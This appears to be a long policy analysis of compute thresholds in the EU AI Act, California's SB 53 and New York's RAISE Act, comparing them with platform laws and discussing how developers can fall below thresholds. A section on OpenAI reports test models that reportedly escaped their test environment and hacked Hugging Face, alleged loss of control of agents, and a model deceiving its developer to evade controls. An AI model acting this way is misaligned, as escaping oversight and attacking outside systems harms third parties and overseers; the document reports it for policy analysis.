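Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main defence of compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. They argue that regulators need an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that compute suits this purpose better than the alternatives, though they do not claim that it measures danger. Compute correlates with capability. A developer can calculate it cheaply before anyone can test the model, and outsiders can in principle verify it from records of chip use. They say tests of the model itself should then determine what precautions are necessary.

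Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold will fail to identify the risky models. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, outperformed a year later. By the usual estimate of training compute (six times parameters times training tokens), Falcon took 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Llama took about a fifth of that, 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

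Events since then have supported Hooker on capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's leading reasoning model of the time on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training that model therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

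A fixed compute threshold therefore corresponds to a different level of capability every year. Compute can still help compare models from the same period, because a company with more chips can copy an efficient method and apply it on a larger scale.

The threshold has also become too broad. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, many more than the handful at the frontier when legislators chose the number in 2023. France and Germany had already pushed to raise it, partly to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A higher threshold would exclude models that are no longer remarkable, but it would leave an efficient model like DeepSeek's even further below it, so no single number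 can both exclude the former and include the latter.

Europe's experience supports Heim and Koessler's view that a compute filter is practical. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but chooses it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Companies have been sending the AI Office information about their most advanced models since August 2025, before the office had the power to fine them. This shows that the filter can get developers and a regulator talking, which is most of what Heim and Koessler wanted from it, but not that it selects the right developers.

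The two sides disagree less about what to do next than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker would let thresholds change as the field does, and Heim came to a similar view as co-author of a study for the Commission. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators and experts regularly review the threshold. Europe's version of the threshold is easier to defend than the American one. If the threshold misclassifies a model, the EU can correct the error in either direction because capability remains the legal test, whereas California and New York define frontier models by compute.

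### How far the comparison with feeds holds

A feed is easier to inspect than a training run. The Dutch judge in the Meta case could examine Instagram screen by screen, but outsiders can't watch a developer train a model. They can test the finished model, but they can't tell from its answers whether training took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 2 × 10²⁵. Researchers can estimate training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, but many leading developers don't publish those numbers.

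The closest parallel to training compute is a platform's count of its users, because outsiders can't check a developer's compute figure, just as they couldn't check Telegram's user count. The General Court's approach in Zalando's case would also work for compute. A regulator could presume that all of a developer's compute went into the model unless the developer's records showed otherwise.

Regulators can tell earlier whether a law covers an AI model than whether it covers a feed. New York can't establish a feed's share of users' time until people have used the app for six months, and the feed's effect on teenagers may take years to measure. Before training starts, an AI developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. The law can therefore impose duties before release. It needs to, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a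 harmful feed overnight. But the developer also knows the threshold in advance and can plan to stay below it.

The greatest difference between the feed laws and the frontier laws is in what they require. California's feed law bars companies from offering a profitable product to some users without a parent's consent, and companies have spent two years fighting it in court. The frontier laws mostly require companies to assess risks, take precautions and disclose what they have done, so a company that already tests its models can comply without giving up a product. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. Because companies have had little reason to challenge the definitions, the lack of lawsuits over what counts as a frontier model is weak evidence that they are well drafted.

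Disclosure duties can still be challenged in the United States, though. In the case over California's feed law, the judge allowed the restriction on feeds but blocked the duty to publish annual figures about minors. A developer contesting SB 53 could cite that ruling, although a report on a model's risks is a different kind of statement from a count of users.

Heavier duties would give developers more reason to contest the definitions. If Congress adopted the Senate draft's power to block a model's release, a developer just above the threshold could lose months of sales to a rival just below it, and questions such as whether discarded synthetic data counts would be worth litigating.

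## How a developer can fall outside a compute threshold

In 2024 Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek each released a large language model trained on a similar amount of text. Meta's model took more than eleven times as much compute to train, which put it above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while DeepSeek's stayed below. Ordinary engineering choices, like those behind this difference, can take a model outside a compute threshold. The wording of each law can also do this, because it determines whose computation counts.

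### The formula and two published models

The usual estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A parameter is active if the model uses it to process a given token. Each active parameter needs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust it. These add up to the 6 in the formula.

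| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Llama is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters in total but does not use all of them for every token.

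The European Commission's guidelines give the same formula with the total number of parameters, but only for some dense models. Applying it to all 671 billion of DeepSeek's parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 18 times too high and well above the European threshold. Under the guidelines, providers of models with other designs count the operations in each training pass and multiply by the number of passes, which gives roughly the lower figure. DeepSeek's design therefore reduces the computation actually performed in training.

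Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. In one of the Commission's unnamed examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the 10²³ that the guidelines use to identify a general-purpose model. Another model had 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

### Where the models of 2026 stand

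As of July 2026, the largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If that trend held for a year after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

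That figure is an extrapolation, and there is reason to doubt that it fits any particular model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other developer had used before, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Competitors may therefore have decided that a bigger run was not worth the money. A leading model of 2026 could be several times larger than Grok 4 or somewhat smaller.

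Estimates for single models are also rough, because they multiply two uncertain numbers, the parameter count and the number of training tokens. Suppose an analyst estimates a model's training compute at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but each number could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The true value could then be anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the analyst couldn't tell whether the American laws covered the model.

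Epoch AI's count of large models has the same limits. It includes only notable, publicly announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate, so it omits any model that a company keeps to itself. Epoch identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model it estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

### What each law counts

The table compares the Commission's guidelines with California's law as enacted, taken from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

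| Computation | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Running a model to write private training data | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Running a model to write training data that is publicly available | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the stronger model that wrote the data | Does not count | Not mentioned |
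| Another firm's original training run | Counts if the firm that modifies the model becomes its provider | Counts towards the model's total, but probably not towards the modifier's |
| Answering users' questions | Does not count | Does not count |

The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Many chips run faster with less precise numbers, so a developer that switches to lower precision saves time and money, but its compute count stays the same.

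#### Better methods

A developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less compute can fall below the threshold. None of the laws adjusts for this automatically.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year (an invented rate). If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026, developers could match it with about 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2029 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2030. The 2030 model would be as capable as the original but would fall below every compute threshold for a frontier model.

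Transformer reports that large AI companies also use a great deal of compute on experiments to find the best training recipes. The EU leaves out experiments that only teach engineers something, and the American texts don't mention them. A company could therefore use more compute on research than on its final run and report only the final run. Leaving out this research makes sense if the aim is to describe the model, but it makes the count a poor measure of a company's resources.

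#### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and has 400 billion active parameters. The developer uses it to generate 2 trillion tokens. Each token takes only the two operations per active parameter needed for prediction, so this takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the 2 trillion generated ones.

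Under the EU guidelines, the total is 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2.5% of the compute used for the stronger model. If the developer had used a publicly available data set generated by the same model, the total would fall to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate public synthetic data because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. But a developer slightly above the threshold might then get below it by publishing its synthetic data.

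An early version of New York's bill, on the State Senate's website, counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 kept this rule but applied it only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). If a chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule would have covered models with less than 4% of the compute in the main definition. The March 2026 amendment removed the rule.

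#### Building on another firm's model

A company can download a model whose parameters are public and train it further. In the EU, the company normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed number would have been stricter on companies that modify large models.

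Judging a modification by its proportion of the original model's compute leaves a gap near the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose one firm releases a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second firm modifies it using another 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new version took 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is above the threshold, but the second firm used only 32.5% of the original amount, too little to make it the provider. The first firm isn't responsible for the new version either, because it didn't make it.

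If the second firm adds 2.7 × 10²⁴ instead, it passes one third. The guidelines also require a provider to count the compute used to train any existing weights (the values of a model's parameters) it builds on. On a plain reading, the second firm would have to count 1.07 × 10²⁵ and take on the duties for a model with systemic risk. A 4% increase in its own training compute would take it from no duties as a model provider to the heaviest set.

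The gap could widen if several firms modify a model in turn. If three firms each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the last version will have used about 2.2 times the original compute, but none of them will have passed the one-third threshold. The Commission calls the test "indicative", so it could still decide that one of them was a provider.

It can also be unclear who made a modification. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important in deciding whether the customer or the original provider modified the model.

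California's and New York's laws have no one-third rule. Their definition of a frontier model counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications, so a lightly modified version of a very large model probably still qualifies. But a developer is a "frontier developer" only if it has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has itself used or intended to use enough compute to meet the definition. A modified model can therefore be a frontier model even though no frontier developer is responsible for it in its current form.

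#### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the attempts that reveal something useful. All three laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a developer can measure that compute in more than one way.

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then trains it on a quarter of those tokens, which takes another 3 × 10²⁴. If earlier training took 9.5 × 10²⁵, counting the attempts raises the total from 9.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.02 × 10²⁶, which takes it past the American threshold.

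The EU's general rule of counting all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities favours including the attempts the model makes during reinforcement learning, as does its rule on discarded synthetic data. The American laws refer to "computing for" reinforcement learning, and a court would probably include the attempts because they are part of the method, though neither statute says so explicitly. The EU expressly excludes the compute used to train a separate model to grade the attempts, which the American laws don't mention.

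This choice may affect more developers as the use of reinforcement learning grows. When developers used it only for a small final stage of training, the two counting methods differed too little to matter for most models.

#### More computation at the time of use

A company can also let a finished model work longer on each question. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as much compute, and the answer may be much better.

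No law counts this computation. The EU comes closest to dealing with it, because it can designate a model based on its capabilities, and testing the model with long reasoning could reveal them. California and New York have no comparable power over a model below 10²⁶ FLOP. In the EU, the computation counts if the developer saves the answers and trains a model on them, because the answers are then private synthetic data.

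### Five developers under three laws

Suppose five companies offer their products in all three places, unless noted otherwise, and New York's law is already in force.

- The large laboratory earns $6 billion a year and sells access to a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- The start-up has raised $4 billion and has no revenue. It offers a free chatbot based on a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- The distiller earns $800 million and sells the model from the earlier example, which took 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
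- The modifier earns $700 million. It adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to another firm's open model, which took 1.5 × 10²⁶.
- The in-house developer earns $2 billion. Its strongest model took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and only its own researchers use it, all of them in California. It sells a smaller model, distilled from the strong one, that took 8 × 10²⁴.

| Developer | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Systemic-risk duties | All duties | All duties |
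| Start-up | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Distiller | Ordinary general-purpose duties, unless designated | None | None |
| Modifier | None as a model provider | None | None |
| In-house developer | Ordinary duties for the smaller model; strong model arguable | All duties except those that begin at release | Probably none |

The EU's rules apply even to models that a company supplies free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, so having no sales doesn't exempt the start-up. In the two states, its lack of revenue leaves it with only the basic duties, which include reporting serious safety incidents. New York's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the start-up can't be fined under it for breaching its duties there. The revenue test is based on the previous year's revenue, so if the start-up began selling in January 2027 and earned $900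 million by December, it would become a large developer only in 2028.

The distiller might sell a model almost as capable as the large laboratory's, yet it has no duties in either state. New York's original text would probably have made little difference. At $2 a chip-hour, the distiller's compute cost about $11 million, enough to make its model a frontier model under the deleted rule. But the original text imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, so the rule would mainly have covered small models from companies that also trained large ones.

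The distiller's position would be hard to call circumvention in California, because legislators knew about the gap and chose to leave it for later. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

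The modifier used about 13% of the original compute, far below the EU's one-third threshold. If it had used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (40%), it would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk in the EU but would still have had no duties in California or New York.

Results vary most for the in-house developer. In California it is a large frontier developer even though it does not release its strongest model. It must cover the risks of internal use in its framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. New York imposes a similar duty, but this company's strongest model probably has no link to the state.

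Coverage in the EU depends on whether the company's internal use of its strong model is essential to a service for others. The company could argue that the strong model is only a research tool. A regulator could answer that the smaller model would not exist without the training data the strong one generated. The guidelines don't address that case.

### What companies have reported and withheld

A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above the European threshold should give the model's compute to two significant figures and describe how it estimated that figure. The notification goes to the Commission, so it doesn't by itself let outsiders check the company's estimate.

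California's SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish its compute, even in the transparency report for a new model, so a developer can keep its compute secret without violating the law. New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The state office that receives the statement can ask for more information, which could include compute figures, but a company that believes it is below the threshold would not file a statement.

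Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, as PPC Land reported. The code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and a company that doesn't sign still has the Act's duties. By declining, Meta was neither breaching the Act nor disputing that it was covered.

### The disputes over OpenAI

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public allegation that a company had broken the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own safety framework.

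OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had only proxies for that ability, not a definitive test.

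The concession weakens OpenAI's position, because the company wrote the ambiguous rule and could have clarified it before the release. But it doesn't prove a breach, since an ambiguous rule may still have meant what OpenAI says it meant. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute was over a definition that OpenAI had written for itself, and nobody argued that the company was outside SB 53. Feed laws led to disputes over the wording of statutes. When a law tells companies to write their own safety rules, some of those disputes become disputes over the wording of company documents. Under SB 53, a company can amend its document as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

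A more serious case followed in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

The obstacle to reporting was SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", not its compute threshold. Companies must report these incidents, but most of the listed categories involve death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. A hack that only exposes another company's data can fall outside all of these categories.

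In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models during training and testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The gap may come partly from the law's definition of a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run of that size, but a half-trained model that has used 6 × 10²⁵ operations is arguably not yet a frontier model.

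California sued OpenAI over the hack in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored warning signs and failed to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give the state detailed information about those incidents. No court has tested these allegations yet.

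The complaint's first page cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. California's unfair-competition law lets the state sue over conduct that breaks other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53. But the choice of statutes suggests that a state can sometimes act against a dangerous practice through general laws that have no compute threshold.

### Deliberate avoidance and lobbying

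OpenAI's disputes are about what a covered company has to do. They are not evidence of whether any developer has deliberately kept a model below a threshold, which remains an open question.

A low compute count is weak evidence that a developer meant to avoid the law, because developers have other good reasons to save compute. DeepSeek released V3 before the EU's duties applied, and US export controls limited the chips it could buy. At $2 a chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so a method that uses a tenth less compute saves $14 million, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The European rules give a company more reason to stay below the threshold, since they apply at 10²⁵ FLOP and allow fines of up to 3% of global turnover.

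Evidence that a developer deliberately avoided the threshold would have to come from its decisions. For example, its engineers might have scaled back a planned training run after lawyers pointed out the threshold, or it might have split training between two companies for no technical reason. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't distinguish either case from ordinary cost-saving.

There is better evidence of pressure on the definitions before they became law. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists several ways legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue test for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. A company with $300 million in revenue thus avoided the heavier duties without changing its models or accounts.

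New York narrowed its definition in some respects after Governor Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The agreed amendment dropped the rule on distillation, so most distilled models from companies that have also trained large ones will fall outside the law when it takes effect.

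## Clauses that close gaps and keep a definition current

New York's legislators noticed that a developer could fall below the compute threshold by training a small model on a large one's output. They wrote a clause to cover such models but removed it before the law took effect. Similar clauses have survived elsewhere. The EU forbids large platforms from splitting up their services to stay under a threshold, and it can designate an AI model that falls below the law's compute threshold. California requires officials to review its definitions of frontier models and their developers every year. In August 2026, Meta and most US states instead negotiated the company's duties.

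### Precise rules and open standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), law professor Louis Kaplow compared two ways of writing a law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves part of that decision until after they have acted. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to work out the right limit, while a standard takes more work to apply because drivers have to guess what it means and a court has to decide each time what was excessive.

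Whether a rule or a standard takes less work overall depends on how often it is applied. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and 2 hours to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and 20 to apply. The rule takes 900 more hours to write but saves 18 hours a case, so it takes less work overall after 50 cases. Millions of people drive, so a speed limit easily saves more work than it takes to write. A rule may also save work for very large platforms and frontier models. Only a few dozen companies run such platforms, and fewer train frontier models, but each has to apply the definition to every major redesign or training run, and Kaplow counts the cost of that legal advice too.

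McBarnet's account of creative compliance explains how a precise rule can fail even when it is easy to apply. Her main example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Accounting rules let a company keep a separate entity's debts off its own balance sheet if, among other conditions, an outside investor supplied equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. Enron and its advisers designed entities around that threshold, so investors didn't see debts that Enron might have to cover. Some of the entities fell short of even 3%, and keeping their debts off the balance sheet broke the rules. If the law had required accounts to reflect who really bore the risk, meeting the 3% threshold would not have been a defence.

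McBarnet doesn't think standards are a complete answer. Companies ask regulators what a standard means, and the guidance they get can become new rules to work around. She argues that managers' attitudes to the law also have to change.

The EU's Digital Markets Act and AI Act combine the two approaches. Each uses a numerical threshold to decide most cases and a standard that lets officials correct the threshold.

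### Splitting a service to stay under the threshold

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) is a competition law for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. It presumes that a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU is an important gateway to customers. The company must also have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. Because the user thresholds apply to each service, a company could try to present one service with 60 million users as three with 20 million each.

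Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits a company from using contractual, commercial, technical or any other means to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services in order to circumvent the Act's thresholds. If a company does so, the Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper. The Commission can also demand information when it suspects a split.

Apple's dispute over its App Store shows how the clause works in practice, although the European Commission did not accuse Apple of circumvention. Apple argued in 2023 that it ran five app stores, one each for iPhones, iPads, Macs, Apple TVs and watches, and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. (AppleInsider reported a similar argument that Safari was three browsers.) Apple noted that the stores had different catalogues and layouts, and that people used some much more often than others. The Commission's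 decision designating Apple, *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), attributed these differences to the devices. The Commission treated the five stores as one service because developers used all of them to offer apps and customers used them to get apps. Apple's own developer agreements also referred to a single App Store.

The General Court (2026) agreed with the Commission on 8 July and held that the definition of an app store does not depend on the device. It also cited Article 13 as a reason for letting the Commission consider any relevant evidence that several services are really one.

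The Commission won mainly because of the test of whether people use the services for the same purpose. That test requires evidence of how people use the services, not of why the company separated them, whereas the ban in Article 13 depends on motive. Apple's operating systems show why this difference matters. Apple says iPhones and iPads shared one system until 2019, when it began offering iPadOS separately. iPadOS alone did not meet the thresholds. But the Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act only in December 2020, so Apple is very unlikely to have split the systems to escape it. The Commission accepted that the two systems were separate and used another power to designate iPadOS.

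A clause like Article 13 would close some loopholes in feed and AI laws. It would stop a platform from moving teenagers to a separate app to escape Florida's HB 3. It could also stop an AI developer from dividing a training run between two subsidiaries so that neither passed the threshold. But it wouldn't stop a platform from adding a chat function to push its feed below New York's 20% threshold, because that involves combining services instead of splitting them. It also wouldn't cover three unrelated firms that each add 30% to a model's compute, since none of them has split anything.

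Article 13 also protects users' choices once a company is covered. A gatekeeper may not degrade a service for people who exercise their rights under the Act, or make those rights unduly difficult to exercise by presenting the options in a non-neutral way. The Digital Services Act has no equally explicit rule against degradation. Such a rule would have given Bits of Freedom a direct basis for demanding that Instagram's chronological feed include messages. The Dutch courts dealt with the resets but left that question open.

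Figures in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the Digital Markets Act, suggest that how a platform presents a choice matters a great deal. Gatekeepers must ask users before combining their personal data across services. More than 45% of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% refuse on some consent screens. Although these figures concern data rather than feeds, Article 38 might have had much more effect if it had required a screen that made users choose.

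### Designating what the numbers miss

The Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper even if its service falls below the user thresholds. It opened an investigation into iPadOS on 5 September 2023 (LexBlog, *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road*, 2025) and designated Apple as a gatekeeper for iPadOS on 29 April 2024.

In November 2025, the Commission opened similar investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud computing services. The Act expressly covers cloud services, but the main providers had told the Commission that theirs did not meet the thresholds. Respondents to the Commission's review thought the definitions of "business users" and "end users" made the thresholds hard for a cloud service to meet. A compute threshold can miss an efficient AI model for a similar reason, because compute no longer tracks what the legislature cared about.

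Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model that used less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, which officials may estimate from cost, time or energy use
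- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the annex presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

This power could cover the distiller's model from the earlier example, despite its low compute of 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if tests showed that it matched the leading models. It could also cover a model that became powerful through a better training method or through longer reasoning when it answers. It would not cover a model that a developer kept for its own research and never placed on the market, and it would not settle who is responsible for a modified model.

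Annex XIII doesn't specify how much weight each criterion carries. Suppose a company sells a modest customer-service model to 12,000 European shops. The model would pass the test for reach, although its capabilities would be far below the frontier. The Commission would have to explain why reach alone was or was not enough to designate it. The Commission is not known to have designated any AI model below the threshold, so nobody can yet tell how it would weigh the criteria.

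### When the presumption is wrong

Numerical thresholds also cover some services that they shouldn't, and both Acts let a company rebut the presumption. The Digital Markets Act has produced the better record. By April 2026, the Commission had received 15 rebuttal requests, of which it accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five. For example, it did not designate Gmail and Outlook.com, although they met the thresholds, partly because email is based on open standards.

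Companies won almost half of their challenges before any investigation, which suggests that the thresholds often cover services that are not gateways. But companies presumably contest the weakest designations, so the rate for all services above the thresholds would be lower. The Commission's staff think the thresholds are set correctly because officials can fix errors in both directions. That is a better argument for combining numerical thresholds with a standard than for the thresholds themselves.

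California and New York have no comparable procedure for correcting the number in either direction.

### Changing the number itself

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This is much faster than amending the Act, but the threshold has not changed since the legislature set it in 2024.

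Which way the threshold should move depends on what the Commission wants it to do. If it is meant to keep pace with the largest models, whose compute has grown about fivefold a year, it would rise from 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years. If it is meant to keep covering models as capable as a 10²⁵ model is today, and better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year (the invented rate used earlier), it would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period, a factor of 225 below the first figure.

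The Act's comparison with "the most advanced models" supports raising the threshold. Someone who worries that a model of a given ability could help an amateur build a weapon would want to lower it, because the danger doesn't shrink when other models improve. The legislature has to decide whether the law covers only the most advanced models or every model that reaches a certain level of capability, since a power to update the threshold can't settle that disagreement.

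#### California's annual review

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible, but few of the feed laws would do well on all of them. New York's 20% test, for instance, is impossible to apply before launch and hard to verify from outside.

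The department could, for example, recommend a spending test to cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue. It is less likely to recommend covering the distiller, because the statute directs it to aim the definitions at models and developers at the frontier. The list also omits "critical safety incident", whose definition left OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face outside the reporting rules. A review clause that covers only the scope definition can therefore miss a gap in the duty that may be just as important.

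The department can only recommend changes to the definition. If it proposed one in January 2027 and the legislature passed a bill that year, the new definition would normally apply from January 2028. Developers would have plenty of notice, but the evidence behind the new definition would already be a year old.

#### Leaving a definition

Keeping a law current can also mean removing a service from its scope. On 23 April 2025, the European Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from Meta's designation under the Digital Markets Act. Meta had taken extra steps to stop businesses from selling to consumers there, and the Commission found that the service had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024.

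This is a rare documented case of a company falling below a threshold by changing how people use its service. It doesn't count as circumvention if the businesses really left, because the Act regulates gateways between businesses and consumers, and Marketplace was no longer much of one. The Commission checked the evidence before it released Meta from its obligations for Marketplace. A regulator would find it hard to check a compute figure that only the developer can see.

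### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's original RAISE bill tried to close a gap by providing that a model made through "knowledge distillation" could count as a frontier model. The term meant supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The signed version covered only distillation that cost more than $5 million in compute, and the March 2026 amendment deleted the clause.

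Such a clause is appealing because engineers know whether they are doing what it describes. A company that generates 2 trillion tokens with a frontier model and trains a smaller model on them can tell that the clause applies without waiting for a regulator's decision. It would be harder to say whether the smaller model's capabilities were "similar". If it matched the larger one at programming but was much worse at biology, the developer and the state could each find a benchmark to support their view.

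The clause also depended on where the training data came from. It covered models distilled from a model above the compute threshold, so a model distilled from one of those distilled models would have escaped. A developer that bought its training data might not know which model had generated it. Even without these gaps, the clause would have done little about a company that made only distilled models, because of the original text's $100 million spending test.

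The European power of designation handles distillation better in principle, because it depends on what the model can do rather than how the developer made it. New York's clause would have given developers more certainty. A legislature could use both, automatically covering models made with a named technique and designating models made with techniques invented later.

### The terms Meta negotiated

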